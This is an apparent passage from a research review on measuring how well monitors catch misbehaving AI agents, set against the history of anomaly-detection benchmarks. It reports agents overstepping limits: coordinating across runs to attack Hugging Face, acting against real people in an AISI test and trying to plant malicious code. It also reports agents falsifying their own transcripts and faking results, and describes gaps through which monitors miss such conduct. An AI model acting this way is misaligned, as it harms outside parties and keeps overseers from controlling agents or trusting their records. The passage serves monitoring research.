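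Counting only runs with one intervention also favours Wink. If the first correction fails, the monitor often steps in again, which moves the run into a separate group of 5,360 runs with several interventions. The recovery rate was 79% in that group and 85% across both groups.

A smaller experiment did include a control group. In 711 runs the monitor only watched, and in 759 it also sent corrections. It checked each run every five steps and found misbehaviour in 18.6% of checks without corrections and 15.1% with them, a reduction of about a fifth. This reduction can't be compared directly with the 90%, because Wink acts only after a detection, so every corrected run contains at least one. But the result suggests that many agents either recovered without help or soon did something else wrong.

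The statistical test for this difference treats every check as independent, but runs contributed more than five checks each on average, so the result is less certain than its very small p-value implies. The monitor was also used to evaluate its own success, so the measured rate would fall without any real improvement if the guidance led agents to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't recognize.

The live test also doesn't show whether Wink's detector is better than another, because it measures detection and guidance together. In the team's sample of agents that hadn't recovered, 37% had ignored the guidance, and a more accurate detector wouldn't have helped those agents.

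### Monitoring without labels

Meta could start from its developers' complaints, but a company with a new agent may have no labels at all. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) propose using the variation in a monitor's output instead. They tested the idea on synthetic data because experiments on clients' financial documents aren't permitted. They write that the results resemble what practitioners see in real deployments, but they report no production data.

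Their agent checks a fictional manufacturer's invoices, bank statements and other records for accounting errors. The team ran it on 120 clean sets of documents and on altered copies of 100 of those sets, each with one planted error, such as a total that didn't add up. The errors were in the documents, so a monitor had to notice when the agent had missed one.

The agent had two known defects. It read every document as an invoice, and the component meant to compare documents received nothing to compare. As a result, the agent never reported an error in a document.

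The monitors used rules and statistics to check, for example, whether the documents supported the extracted data and whether a stage took unusually long. They couldn't tell the runs with planted errors from the clean ones. Boston and colleagues conclude that defects in the system's construction hid the errors. The agent behaved much the same with or without an error, so its traces probably contained little evidence of one. The result therefore doesn't show how well these monitors would work on an agent that could do its job.

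The monitors did reveal something about the system itself. Boston and colleagues measured how much the number of findings varied between runs, using the coefficient of variation (CV):

CV = standard deviation / mean

| What the monitor checked | Findings per run | CV | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the extracted data | 45.7 | 0.02 | The agent read every document as an invoice |
| Completeness and timing compared with other runs | 0.44 | 1.25 | Effects of the defects that differed between runs |
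| Whether the agent processed every document | 1 | 0 | Hidden files that the simulator counted as documents |

A CV near zero means that the monitor finds almost the same thing in every run, which points to a fixed cause. The team can learn this without knowing which runs contain errors. A high CV is less informative, because rare findings vary a lot anyway. If findings occurred at random, with an average of λ per run, the expected CV would be:

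CV = 1 / √λ

For 0.44 findings per run, this gives 1.51, so the observed value of 1.25 needs no special explanation. For 45.7 findings per run, it gives 0.15. The observed value of 0.02 is far lower, which is good evidence of a fixed cause.

But an alert can recur in every run without a fault in the agent. The third monitor raised the same alert in all 220 runs because the simulator had counted hidden macOS files, which made ten documents look like twenty. Those alerts made up 220 of the 243 findings that the system sent to people. Boston and colleagues emphasize that this routing spared people from reading the other 10,210 findings, but the saving follows mostly from the severity levels that the team had assigned to the monitors in advance.

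### Figures from AI companies and cloud providers

Anthropic monitors its own agents, but its published figures are hard to turn into detection rates. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), about half of the tokens from its agent software reach a monitor that reads both prompts and replies. A second stage removes false positives and passes about 50 runs a week to researchers for review. Calculating a flag rate would require the total number of runs, and the weekly figure doesn't show how many of the 50 contained a real problem.

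Incomplete coverage lowers the recall of the whole arrangement. If anomalies are equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic:

overall recall = share of traffic monitored × recall on that traffic

A monitor that catches 80% of anomalies but reads only half of the traffic catches 40% overall.

Anthropic's search through old records for security incidents involving agents with internet access shows how much coverage matters. The first scan left out a set of transcripts in which agents also had such access. Anthropic found those transcripts in August 2026, while gathering material for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January. A better detector wouldn't have found it in the first scan, because the scan didn't include those transcripts.

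Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests, training and other internal work. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again. The company already knew about all four when it designed the search, so finding them doesn't show that the search has a recall of 100%. The 1.9% isn't a rate of misbehaviour, because many agents have good reasons to use web addresses.

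The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results. These cases show that such behaviour happens repeatedly, but we can't tell how often without knowing the total number of runs.

Companies that use agents can also buy monitoring. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that looks for tool misuse, privilege abuse, endless loops and similar problems. Simple statistical and machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions, a more thorough analysis then checks whether they contain a threat, and a third layer examines individual tool calls. The overview gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

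This design saves money because the expensive analysis reads only some of the traffic. But a session that the first layer passes over never reaches the second. If the first layer flags 70% of anomalous sessions and the second correctly confirms 90% of those, the service finds 63% of them:

0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63

A customer who reviewed only the final alerts could measure their precision but would have no way of knowing about the other 37%.

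*Beyond Capability Benchmarks* (Zhang, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) studies problems that customers noticed themselves, using more than 33,000 support cases about language models on Google Cloud. The cases cover seven model families over 26 months. The study uses details such as priority, type of fault and response time, but not the text of the cases. It builds a monthly profile of each model from these details and uses similar models to predict outcomes such as how many of its cases will need escalation.

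Most cases were routine requests for a higher usage quota, which hid much of the pattern. The team's predictions explained 3% of the variation in escalation rates with these requests included, but 59% for the 5,534 technical cases alone. A company that counts every complaint as an anomaly could have the same problem.

These data can help a support team plan its staffing, but they can't test an agent monitor because each profile covers a model over a month rather than a single run. The data also include only the problems that customers report.

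### Abnormal behaviour across many runs

Most of the detectors described so far examine one run, or one step within it, at a time. They can miss coordination between agents, as an incident in July 2026 shows. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

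Some agents ran experiments that might make them fail their own task but would give other agents useful information. A monitor that sees only one such trace might record a poor attempt at the task. The agent may have run the experiment because another agent requested it, and that request may have been part of a third agent's plan. METR examined 30 randomly chosen runs and found that nine of the agents had received work that could be traced to one coordinating agent.

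Single traces did contain clues. Agents expressed excitement at finding one another, and some recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway. An LLM judge with access to their reasoning might well have flagged those runs, but one trace wouldn't have shown whether the agent was acting alone or as part of a group of 700. To distinguish the two, a monitor would have to compare runs, perhaps by counting contacts between agents that should have none. Even one contact would be abnormal in this setting, so the monitor wouldn't need many labelled examples.

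The incident also casts doubt on the traces. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. The detectors in MAADBench and CatchBench treat a trace as an accurate record. If an agent can change the record, a monitor needs a second source to check it against, such as a log kept by the tool that carried out the action.

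METR's datasets missed a small part of the communication and activity related to the attack. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so they don't present every count as exact.

### The same action, allowed or forbidden

A second incident that month occurred during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which agents were supposed to behave like attackers. Seven models tried to solve a security challenge in simulated computer networks. AISI switched off the developers' misuse filters and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code,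 and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

An outlier detector trained on normal runs would have had difficulty here, because those runs also contain attacks and internet traffic. Allowed and forbidden actions often differed in their targets. To tell them apart, a monitor needs a trace that identifies each action's target and a list of what the agent may act on.

Comparing the agent's actions with its instructions might not have been enough either. AISI hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. An LLM judge with the same prompt might have reached the same conclusion.

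AISI had no monitor designed for this evaluation, but its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff traced the alert to one run and stopped everything within an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert analysis, and found the other nine affected runs.

People rarely check every unflagged run in this way, and the result shows how incomplete the first alert was. AISI was using a general security tool and shut down the test soon after the first alert, so the result does not establish a recall of 10% for agent monitors.

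The share of affected runs can't be used to predict the rate in other settings. It was 8% overall but about 21% for one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs, calculated from the report's counts). Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. Some agents also found and used instructions that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs weren't independent. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

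### Why companies rarely release their traces

Other researchers could use the traces to test their own detectors and look for problems that the first monitor missed, but personal data is one obstacle to sharing them. A real trace of the kettle refund would contain the customer's e-mail address, order and conversation, and anything else the agent read in the shop's database. Google Cloud's anomaly service requires customers to record the full text of prompts and replies, so the companies best equipped to monitor their agents in this way also hold the most sensitive records.

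Removing the case text would protect customers but would also hide faults such as the refund without consent. Zhang, Miranda and colleagues worked without any case text but still can't release their raw data because of Google's internal rules and its duty of confidentiality to customers.

Traces can also reveal trade secrets. Meta's coding assistant works with the company's own code and has access to more than a thousand tools, many connected to internal systems. METR had unusually good access for an outside investigator, and its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 passages and removed some figures to protect its intellectual property.

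Publishing traces may make a monitor easier to evade. rud.is reports that Anthropic withheld details of certain weaknesses in its monitoring from the public version of its risk report, to keep them out of search engines and model training data. A collection of runs that a monitor had missed would reveal the same kind of weakness, but it is also the data another team would need most to build a better monitor.

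Long traces are also expensive to read. METR's investigation concentrated on about 1,300 transcripts. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and the investigation used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, though the credits also paid for experiments and analysing the messages. An ordinary customer service run would be far shorter and cheaper to read. But a company preparing a public dataset would have to check every run for names, passwords and confidential documents, and missing just one could expose a customer.

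For now, outsiders have to rely on the figures companies choose to publish. They can't run a second detector on Meta's runs to see whether it flags the same 12,499 or any of the other 30,308.

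## What shared benchmarks did in older fields of anomaly detection

A public benchmark would let outsiders test a second detector on the same runs, which they can't do with Meta's data. Researchers who detect anomalies in network traffic, sensor readings, system logs and tables have had such benchmarks for years, and their experience shows how far a benchmark can settle comparisons between detectors.

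### Network traffic

An intrusion detection system reads network traffic and flags attacks. In 1998 and 1999, MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared several of these systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to the laboratory's *DARPA Intrusion Detection evaluation*, these were the first formal evaluations of such systems. The laboratory measured each system's detection and false alarm rates. It also gave the data to other researchers, who could then repeat a test instead of trusting a developer's own figures.

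The benchmark's weakness was its data. McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) argued that some of the evaluation's methods were questionable and might have biased the results. McHugh also objected that the evaluators had published little about how they validated the test data, which matters because they had simulated the normal traffic. If simulated traffic is more regular than real traffic, attacks stand out more and false alarms are rarer than they would be on a real network.

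Researchers kept using the data anyway, mostly in the form of KDD Cup 99, a table of network connections made from the 1998 traffic for a data-mining contest. Ten years after the contest, Tavallaee and colleagues reported that about three-quarters of its records were duplicates. If 900 of 1,000 attack records are copies of one flooding attack and the other 100 are all different, a detector that recognizes only the flood has a recall of 90%. With the duplicates removed, it catches only 1 of 101 attack records. Tavallaee and colleagues released NSL-KDD, a version without duplicates.

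In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why so few detectors based on machine learning had moved from the laboratory into operation. They argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things it has seen before than at finding new attacks. Normal traffic also varies enormously, and each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Even when an alert correctly flags unusual activity, the operator still needs to know whether that activity is harmful or breaks a rule. A detector can improve its score on KDD Cup 99 without solving any of these problems.

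A newer dataset, CIC-IDS2017, was meant to be more realistic. It contains more than 2.8 million labelled flows (summaries of exchanges between two machines). *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) dates the traffic to five days in July 2017. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists the errors that users later reported, including duplicated packets, badly constructed flows, inconsistent timestamps and wrong labels.

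Some of the attacks were also too easy to find. *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (2023) reports that even a decision tree, one of the simplest trained models, could separate them perfectly from normal traffic. The dataset gives every flow from outside the network the firewall's address, although the attacks came from several machines. A detector that reads addresses could just learn that address.

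Researchers who used the same dataset didn't always run the same test. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared a dataset's original class counts with those in later papers and found that researchers had interpreted it differently, with some leaving out whole types of attack.

Engelen and colleagues published a corrected release, and Lanvin and colleagues showed that the errors had substantially changed reported performance. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which describes both studies, uses the corrected release but also removes duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, and excludes two types of attack. These choices are sensible, but they create another version of the test. *Hybrid Topological Data Analysis and LSTM Networks for Enhanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) still calls CIC-IDS2017 a top standard and describes the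 original release without mentioning its errors.

### Time series: anomalies that one line of code can find

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as the temperature of a pump every minute. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined the most popular collections, from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a group they call OMNI. They considered a problem trivial if a single line of basic code could solve it. The simplest such line flags a point when the value has jumped by more than a fixed amount b:

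|x_t − x_(t−1)| > b

Lines of code like this solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series, or 86.1%. For 193 of them, the line only had to check the size of one jump, while the others needed a threshold that adapted to recent values. Wu and Keogh used the anomaly labels to find the best settings for each series, so these lines wouldn't find 86% of anomalies in new data. But their success shows that a complex detector's high score on these series is poor evidence that the complexity helps.

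Many labels were also doubtful. Numenta's record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, such as Independence Day and a large protest. A detector that found only those events would score zero. One of the five labelled anomalies was attributed to the New York marathon but was caused by the clocks changing that day.

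They found two further flaws. In some series, more than half of the test data was one long anomaly. In others, anomalies tended to come near the end, because machines often run until they fail. A rule that always flagged the last point would do well on those series. The last-step rule for failed τ-bench runs relies on a similar pattern.

Wu and Keogh wanted researchers to abandon all four collections and published the UCR archive to replace them. The archive has 250 series, each with exactly one anomaly.

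### How point adjustment rewards guessing

The usual scoring method had a separate flaw. Under a rule called point adjustment, a detector that flags any point in an anomalous stretch gets credit for the whole stretch, but false alarms still count one point at a time. Crediting the whole stretch seems reasonable, since one alert may be enough for an engineer to act.

In the example below, points 4 to 8 are anomalous. Detector A flags two scattered points. Detector B starts flagging one point late and continues for two points after the anomaly ends.

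| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | | | | × | × | × | × | × | | |
| Detector A | | × | | | | × | | | | |
| Detector B | | | | | × | × | × | × | × | × |

Without adjustment, B is clearly better:

A: F1 = 2 × 1 / (2 + 5) = 0.29

B: F1 = 2 × 4 / (6 + 5) = 0.73

Point adjustment adds the missing anomalous points to each detector's flags. Both now have five true positives, but A has one false alarm and B has two:

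A: F1 = 2 × 5 / (6 + 5) = 0.91

B: F1 = 2 × 5 / (7 + 5) = 0.83

Detector A could have chosen its points at random. If a detector flags each point with probability q, its chance of hitting a stretch of L points at least once is:

1 − (1 − q)^L

A detector that flags each point at random with probability q = 0.2 has a 67% chance of flagging at least one point in a five-point anomaly. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* that anomalies in the usual benchmarks last 100 to 5,000 points. A detector that flags a random 1% of points would flag at least one point in 99% of 500-point anomalies. If 5% of all points are anomalous, its adjusted F1 would be about 0.91.

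Kim and colleagues showed mathematically that random scores can bring the adjusted F1 close to 1, and in their experiments random scores beat most of the leading detectors. Even without the adjustment, an untrained neural network with random weights did about as well as published methods. They proposed using such a network as a baseline and giving a detector credit for a whole anomalous stretch only when it flags more than K% of it. With K at 50, detector A, which flagged one of the five anomalous points, keeps its F1 of 0.29, while detector B, which flagged four, gets 0.83.

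### Repairing the time-series benchmarks

In *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), Liu and Paparrizos introduced TSB-AD, a benchmark meant to fix both the data and the scoring. It has 1,070 series from 40 datasets, and four people checked the data with the help of detection algorithms. They used it to compare 40 detectors. Liu and Paparrizos rejected the idea that each series should have only one anomaly, because real series often have several, and an archive that labels only the most obvious one treats the rest as normal.

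Old statistical methods did surprisingly well on series with one variable, taking more than half of the top 12 places. A version of principal component analysis, which looks for the main patterns in the data, ranked first. Neural networks were stronger on series with several variables, where they took two of the top three places. When Liu and Paparrizos scored a random detector with point adjustment, it ranked 26th in a comparison with 32 real detectors, ahead of several of them.

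TSB-AD may have introduced a bias of its own. To add more single-variable series, it split up multivariate series, ran detectors on each part, and kept the parts on which at least one detector scored well. This may leave out anomalies that no current method can find. A benchmark for agents would have the same problem if its builders kept only runs that an existing monitor had judged correctly.

For its main ranking, TSB-AD uses a measure called VUS-PR. It combines precision and recall over all thresholds and allows for small errors in timing. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested this and other replacements for point adjustment by giving them random scores. A random detector counted as successful on a series if it reached 90% of the best score among six real detectors. The table shows how often this happened on the UCR archive when Lyu reported only the best of several random attempts:

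| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1, which rewards flags close to the anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| ROC-AUC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The new measures work fairly well for a single attempt, but affiliation-F1 and the measures based on ROC curves fail if researchers try many random seeds and publish the best result. VUS-PR and the other measures based on precision and recall mostly still work in that case, as does Kim and colleagues' stricter rule. The six real detectors were fairly simple, so stronger ones would be harder to beat.

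ROC-AUC is vulnerable here because each series has only one anomaly, which makes a random ranking's score vary widely. The same can happen with a small set of agent runs. For m anomalous and n normal runs, the standard deviation of a random detector's ROC-AUC is:

√((m + n + 1) / (12 × m × n))

Dubey's 30 runs without injected faults included 11 failures. With so few runs, a random detector's score has a standard deviation of 0.11, and the best of ten random detectors would score about 0.67 on average. With hundreds of anomalies, as in MAADBench, the best of ten would score only slightly above chance.

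Some researchers have adopted the repairs. *PaAno* (2026), which introduces a new detector, uses TSB-AD and drops point adjustment. But time-series researchers still have no single standard. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) lists several competing benchmarks and adds another. There is also no single best detector. Liu, Lee and Paparrizos observe in *TSB-AutoAD* that a method that works well on one dataset may fail on another.

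Shared data did let outsiders find these problems. Wu and Keogh could plot the taxi record and see the missing holidays, but they could make no claims about the private datasets that some papers used. But for several years, researchers may have chosen methods because they did well on trivial anomalies and under a scoring rule that favours noise.

### System logs

Large computer systems write millions of log messages, and a detector looks for groups of messages that suggest a fault. Two datasets have dominated research on log anomaly detection. HDFS comes from a distributed file system that ran on more than 2,000 rented machines for 38.7 hours, and BGL comes from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer.

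Le and Zhang (2022) concluded in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* that log-based anomaly detection was still unsolved, although most deep-learning detectors had reported an F1 above 0.9 on HDFS. They tested five of these detectors on four public datasets while varying how they prepared the data. Results changed significantly with the choice of training data, the way messages were grouped, the share of anomalies, and labeling errors.

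How logs are divided into training and test sets matters because logs change over time. Suppose a software update introduces a new message in the third week. If researchers divide the logs at random, some copies of that message end up in the training set, so the test doesn't show how the detector would handle the message when it first appears in use. *Try with Simpler* (2023) therefore trains only on logs written before the test logs. This made unseen messages a particular problem on BGL, which covers a longer period than HDFS. A company testing an agent monitor could likewise train it on runs from before a model update and test it on later ones.

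Grouping messages differently can change how hard the test is, even when the messages stay the same. If 1% of messages are bad and spread at random, and a group counts as anomalous when it contains at least one of them, then 18% of groups of 20 messages are anomalous, compared with 63% of groups of 100. Real faults tend to come in bursts, which would make the difference smaller. Designers of agent benchmarks face the same choice when they decide whether to score steps or whole runs.

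A few wrong training labels can also sharply lower a detector's score. According to *LogCDM* (2026), Le and Zhang found that 1% of wrong labels lowered the LogRobust detector's score by 37%. LogCDM, a newer detector, lost only 0.029 in F1 on HDFS and 0.045 on BGL at the same noise level. *LogCDM* attributes this to the detector's design, part of which learns only from normal logs.

OpenClawBench's silver labels also contain errors, and the harm could be harder to see because one model labelled both the training and the test runs. If a detector learns that model's mistakes from the training runs, repeating them on the test runs is scored as correct.

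HDFS and BGL let Le and Zhang change one choice at a time and see how the score changed. For years before that, however, researchers had compared scores above 0.9 that depended partly on those choices.

### Tables of data

*ADBench* (2022) tested 30 algorithms on 57 tables, some of them made from images and text, to avoid relying on one or two datasets. According to *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Rothlauf and colleagues, 2025), the algorithms performed much alike overall, and differences appeared only when ADBench separated the types of anomaly. Local Outlier Factor, for example, ranked low overall but was best at finding cases that are unusual compared with their close neighbours. On MAADBench, the same method did worse than guessing.

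Röchner and colleagues then tested a deliberately crude rule on ADBench. It learns the usual range of each column from normal data, ignoring the lowest and highest 5%, and gives each new case a score:

score = columns with a value outside the usual range / all columns

A run with unusual values in 3 of 10 columns would score 0.3. The rule ranked second among five methods, behind the recent method DTE and slightly ahead of DeepSVDD (a neural network), GoAD (another recent method) and a one-class support vector machine. None of the differences between the rule and the other four was statistically significant.

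The rule can't detect unusual combinations of ordinary values. A $900 refund may be normal for a television, and $48 is a normal price for a kettle, but a $900 refund for a $48 kettle is wrong. If both amounts are within their usual ranges, the rule scores this run 0.

Röchner and colleagues conclude that averages over many different datasets can hide real progress. If a new detector improves ROC-AUC by 0.10 on five of the 57 tables and changes nothing on the others, its average rises by less than 0.01. They prefer separate tests for different uses, such as detecting card fraud or errors in medical records. Their experiment covers only five methods with standard settings, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the methods are equally good.

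*ADBench*'s breadth was still useful, because a small set of tables could not have shown how much the results depend on the type of anomaly. The evidence of harm is also weaker than for network traffic or time series. Röchner and colleagues warn that researchers tune their methods to familiar test sets, but they don't measure how much this has inflated scores. Among other remedies, they recommend publishing the data but keeping the anomalies secret, as the organizers of a particle-physics challenge did.

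### How far the comparison with agents goes

Several of these problems have already appeared in agent benchmarks. The order of a list gave a perfect score on part of CatchBench, much as a single line of code solved Yahoo's series. A version of point adjustment could appear too, if researchers count detection by run but false alarms by step. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of steps at random. In runs of 50 steps, it would flag at least one step in 92% of the anomalous runs:

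1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92

The researchers could then report 92% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, even though the monitor would also flag 92% of normal runs.

Unlike the older data, agent traces are open-ended text. Wu and Keogh found most of the flaws in the time-series collections by plotting them, and the taxi record fits on one screen. Most traces in AgentChaosBench are far too long for that, so a mislabelled run is much harder to notice. The meaning of the text also depends on the task and the company's rules. The same refund may be right at one shop and forbidden at another, which widens the gap Sommer and Paxson described between unusual and harmful behaviour.

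An LLM judge, however, can read those rules and apply them to runs unlike any it has seen, while the older detectors could learn only from the data they received. That ability weakens Sommer and Paxson's first objection, that machine learning is poor at finding new problems. But a judge may have been trained on a public benchmark, including its answers, which is a risk that earlier fields hardly faced. Liu and Paparrizos raise this concern about MOMENT, a large time-series model whose training data included anomaly-detection datasets.

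Agents can also change faster than the systems monitored in older fields. Network traffic changes too, yet researchers still test detectors on traffic from 2017. An agent can change overnight when its operator switches models, and the performance of Dubey's monitor fell almost to chance when he moved it to another model without recalibrating it. A fixed collection of agent runs may therefore go out of date before outsiders have time to check it. Yahoo's collection had been public for about five years when Wu and Keogh published their critique.

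Replacing datasets quickly could keep a flawed one from staying in use as long as KDD Cup 99 did. MAADBench's escape rooms, for example, are easy to rerun with each new model. But scores on the old and new runs wouldn't be comparable, so researchers would also have to retest older detectors on the new runs.

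## How to design a realistic monitoring evaluation

A company that has to choose a monitor before a standard benchmark exists can run its own evaluation and avoid many of the problems that distorted earlier ones. The first thing to consider is the share of anomalous runs in the test, because changing it can make the same monitor look excellent or useless.

### Rare anomalies and false alarms

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed why alerts for rare events are often wrong. One of his examples is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick.

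Axelsson imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one normal record in 100,000, about a third of its alerts would still be false. Axelsson believed that operators who see too many false alarms soon learn to ignore every alarm.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the agent completes 10,000 runs:

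| | 0.5% of runs anomalous | 20% of runs anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous runs | 50 | 2,000 |
| True alarms | 45 | 1,800 |
| False alarms | 498 | 400 |
| Precision | 8% | 82% |

The 0.5% rate is only an example. Meta's classifiers flagged 29.2% of its coding runs, but a shop that looks only for forbidden refunds might expect a far lower rate.

For any prevalence π, recall R and false-positive rate F:

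precision = π × R / (π × R + (1 − π) × F)

Prevalence can also change which of two monitors looks better. Compare the monitor above with a more cautious one that has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%:

| | F1 at 0.5% | F1 at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive monitor (90% recall, 5% false positives) | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Cautious monitor (50% recall, 0.2% false positives) | 0.53 | 0.66 |

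An evaluator can measure recall on a set with many anomalies, measure the false-positive rate on a separate set of normal runs, and use the two rates to calculate precision for several prevalences. This takes less work than building a test set with only 0.5% anomalies. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict harmful behaviour before it happens, reports precision at a prevalence of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of harmful cases and has a precision of at least 70%. A monitor that only just met both conditions would have a false-positive rate of 2.8%, and its precision would fall to 12% if 0.5% of cases were harmful.

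This calculation assumes that the harmless runs in the test resemble those in use. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs, but 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. Testing on a random sample of real traffic avoids having to guess the proportion of each.

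### How many normal runs a test needs

At a prevalence of 0.5%, the monitor in the example can reach 50% precision only if it raises no more false alarms than true ones. That allows 45 false alarms in 9,950 normal runs, a false-positive rate of about 0.45%.

It takes many normal runs to show that a rate is this low. If a monitor raises no alarms on n independent normal runs, the highest false-positive rate that the result leaves open, with 95% confidence, is:

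F_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

AgentChaosBench has 25 clean control runs. If a detector raises no false alarms on them, that only shows that its false-alarm rate is below about 11%. Showing that the rate is below 0.45% takes about 660 runs with no false alarms, or about 1,050 with one. The runs also have to be independent, so 660 attempts at the same 20 tasks would be much weaker evidence.

Checking 660 runs by hand, at five minutes each, would take 55 hours. When anomalies are rare, the evaluator can save time by running the monitor on a large random sample, having people check the flagged runs, and dividing the number of false alarms by the sample size to estimate the false positive rate. A few of the unflagged runs will be anomalous too, but at a prevalence of 0.5% they hardly change the estimate. The evaluator should mix some unflagged runs into the review, because knowing which runs the monitor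 flagged could influence the reviewers' verdicts.

### Why ROC-AUC hides the problem

ROC-AUC compares one anomalous run with one normal run, so it stays the same however many normal runs there are. It also gives equal weight to parts of the ranking that an operator would never use. Consider two invented monitors:

- Monitor A ranks 80% of anomalies above every normal run and places the other 20% at random among the normal runs.
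- Monitor B ranks every anomaly above 80% of the normal runs but mixes them at random with the other 20%.

Both have a ROC-AUC of 0.90:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

Monitor A can find 80% of anomalies without a false alarm. Monitor B's false-positive rate is always a fifth of its recall until it has found everything, so at a prevalence of 0.5% its precision never exceeds 2.5%:

0.005 / (0.005 + 0.2 × 0.995) = 0.025

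The detectors in Abbasi and colleagues' study show the same effect. One had a ROC-AUC of 0.879 but raised about 12 false alerts for every true one at a prevalence of 2%. Another had a ROC-AUC of 0.936 but still raised about three false alerts for every true one (24% precision), and it found only 68% of the hijacked runs.

Many researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) when anomalies are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes that PR-AUC is generally better, and shows that it can unduly favour improvements for groups with more positive cases. If most bad refunds involve televisions, for example, PR-AUC might favour a monitor that improved on televisions over one that improved on kettles.

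Monitors can also be ranked by precision without knowing the prevalence. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, notes that this ranking is the same at every prevalence because it depends only on the ratio of recall to false-positive rate. But the best tool may still be unusable. At a prevalence of 2%, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 flagged citations were false alarms. Evaluators can use ROC-AUC to summarize ranking, but should choose a monitor by its recall and precision at the threshold they will use.

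### Normal variety and change over time

A random split puts runs from the same week, agent version and model in both training and test sets. Holding some of these out makes the test harder and closer to real use:

| Held out of training | What the test shows |
|---|---|
| The most recent weeks | Whether the monitor copes with new customers and requests |
| The latest agent version | Whether it copes with new instructions or tools |
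| One backbone | Whether it survives a change of model |
| One type of anomaly | Whether it finds failures it has no examples of |

Each of these splits leaves less data for training, and a shop that has only ever used one model can't hold out a backbone model. Results from a single cut-off date can also be misleading. For example, an update in late November coincides with Christmas shopping. Using several cut-off dates helps separate the effects of the update from those of the season.

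New tools can reverse a ranking. Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names in their test runs, so that the detectors treated those tools as new:

| Detector | ROC-AUC, all tools known | ROC-AUC, no tools known |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model using tool names | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| Simple model using tool names and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| Simple model using behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 |

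The worst of the three detectors became the best, and the ranking began to change when about half of the tools were new. The sequence model's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. When the researchers randomly hid some tool names during training, the rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%.

A wholly new dataset is even harder. None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing on AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck, the LLM monitor trained on neither dataset, had a ROC-AUC of about 0.93 on AgentDojo with either Llama 3.3 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 as its backbone. But at a prevalence of 2%, its own decision rule would have had a precision of 10% with Llama and 32% with Claude on AgentDojo, and only 5% with Claude on AgentDrift.

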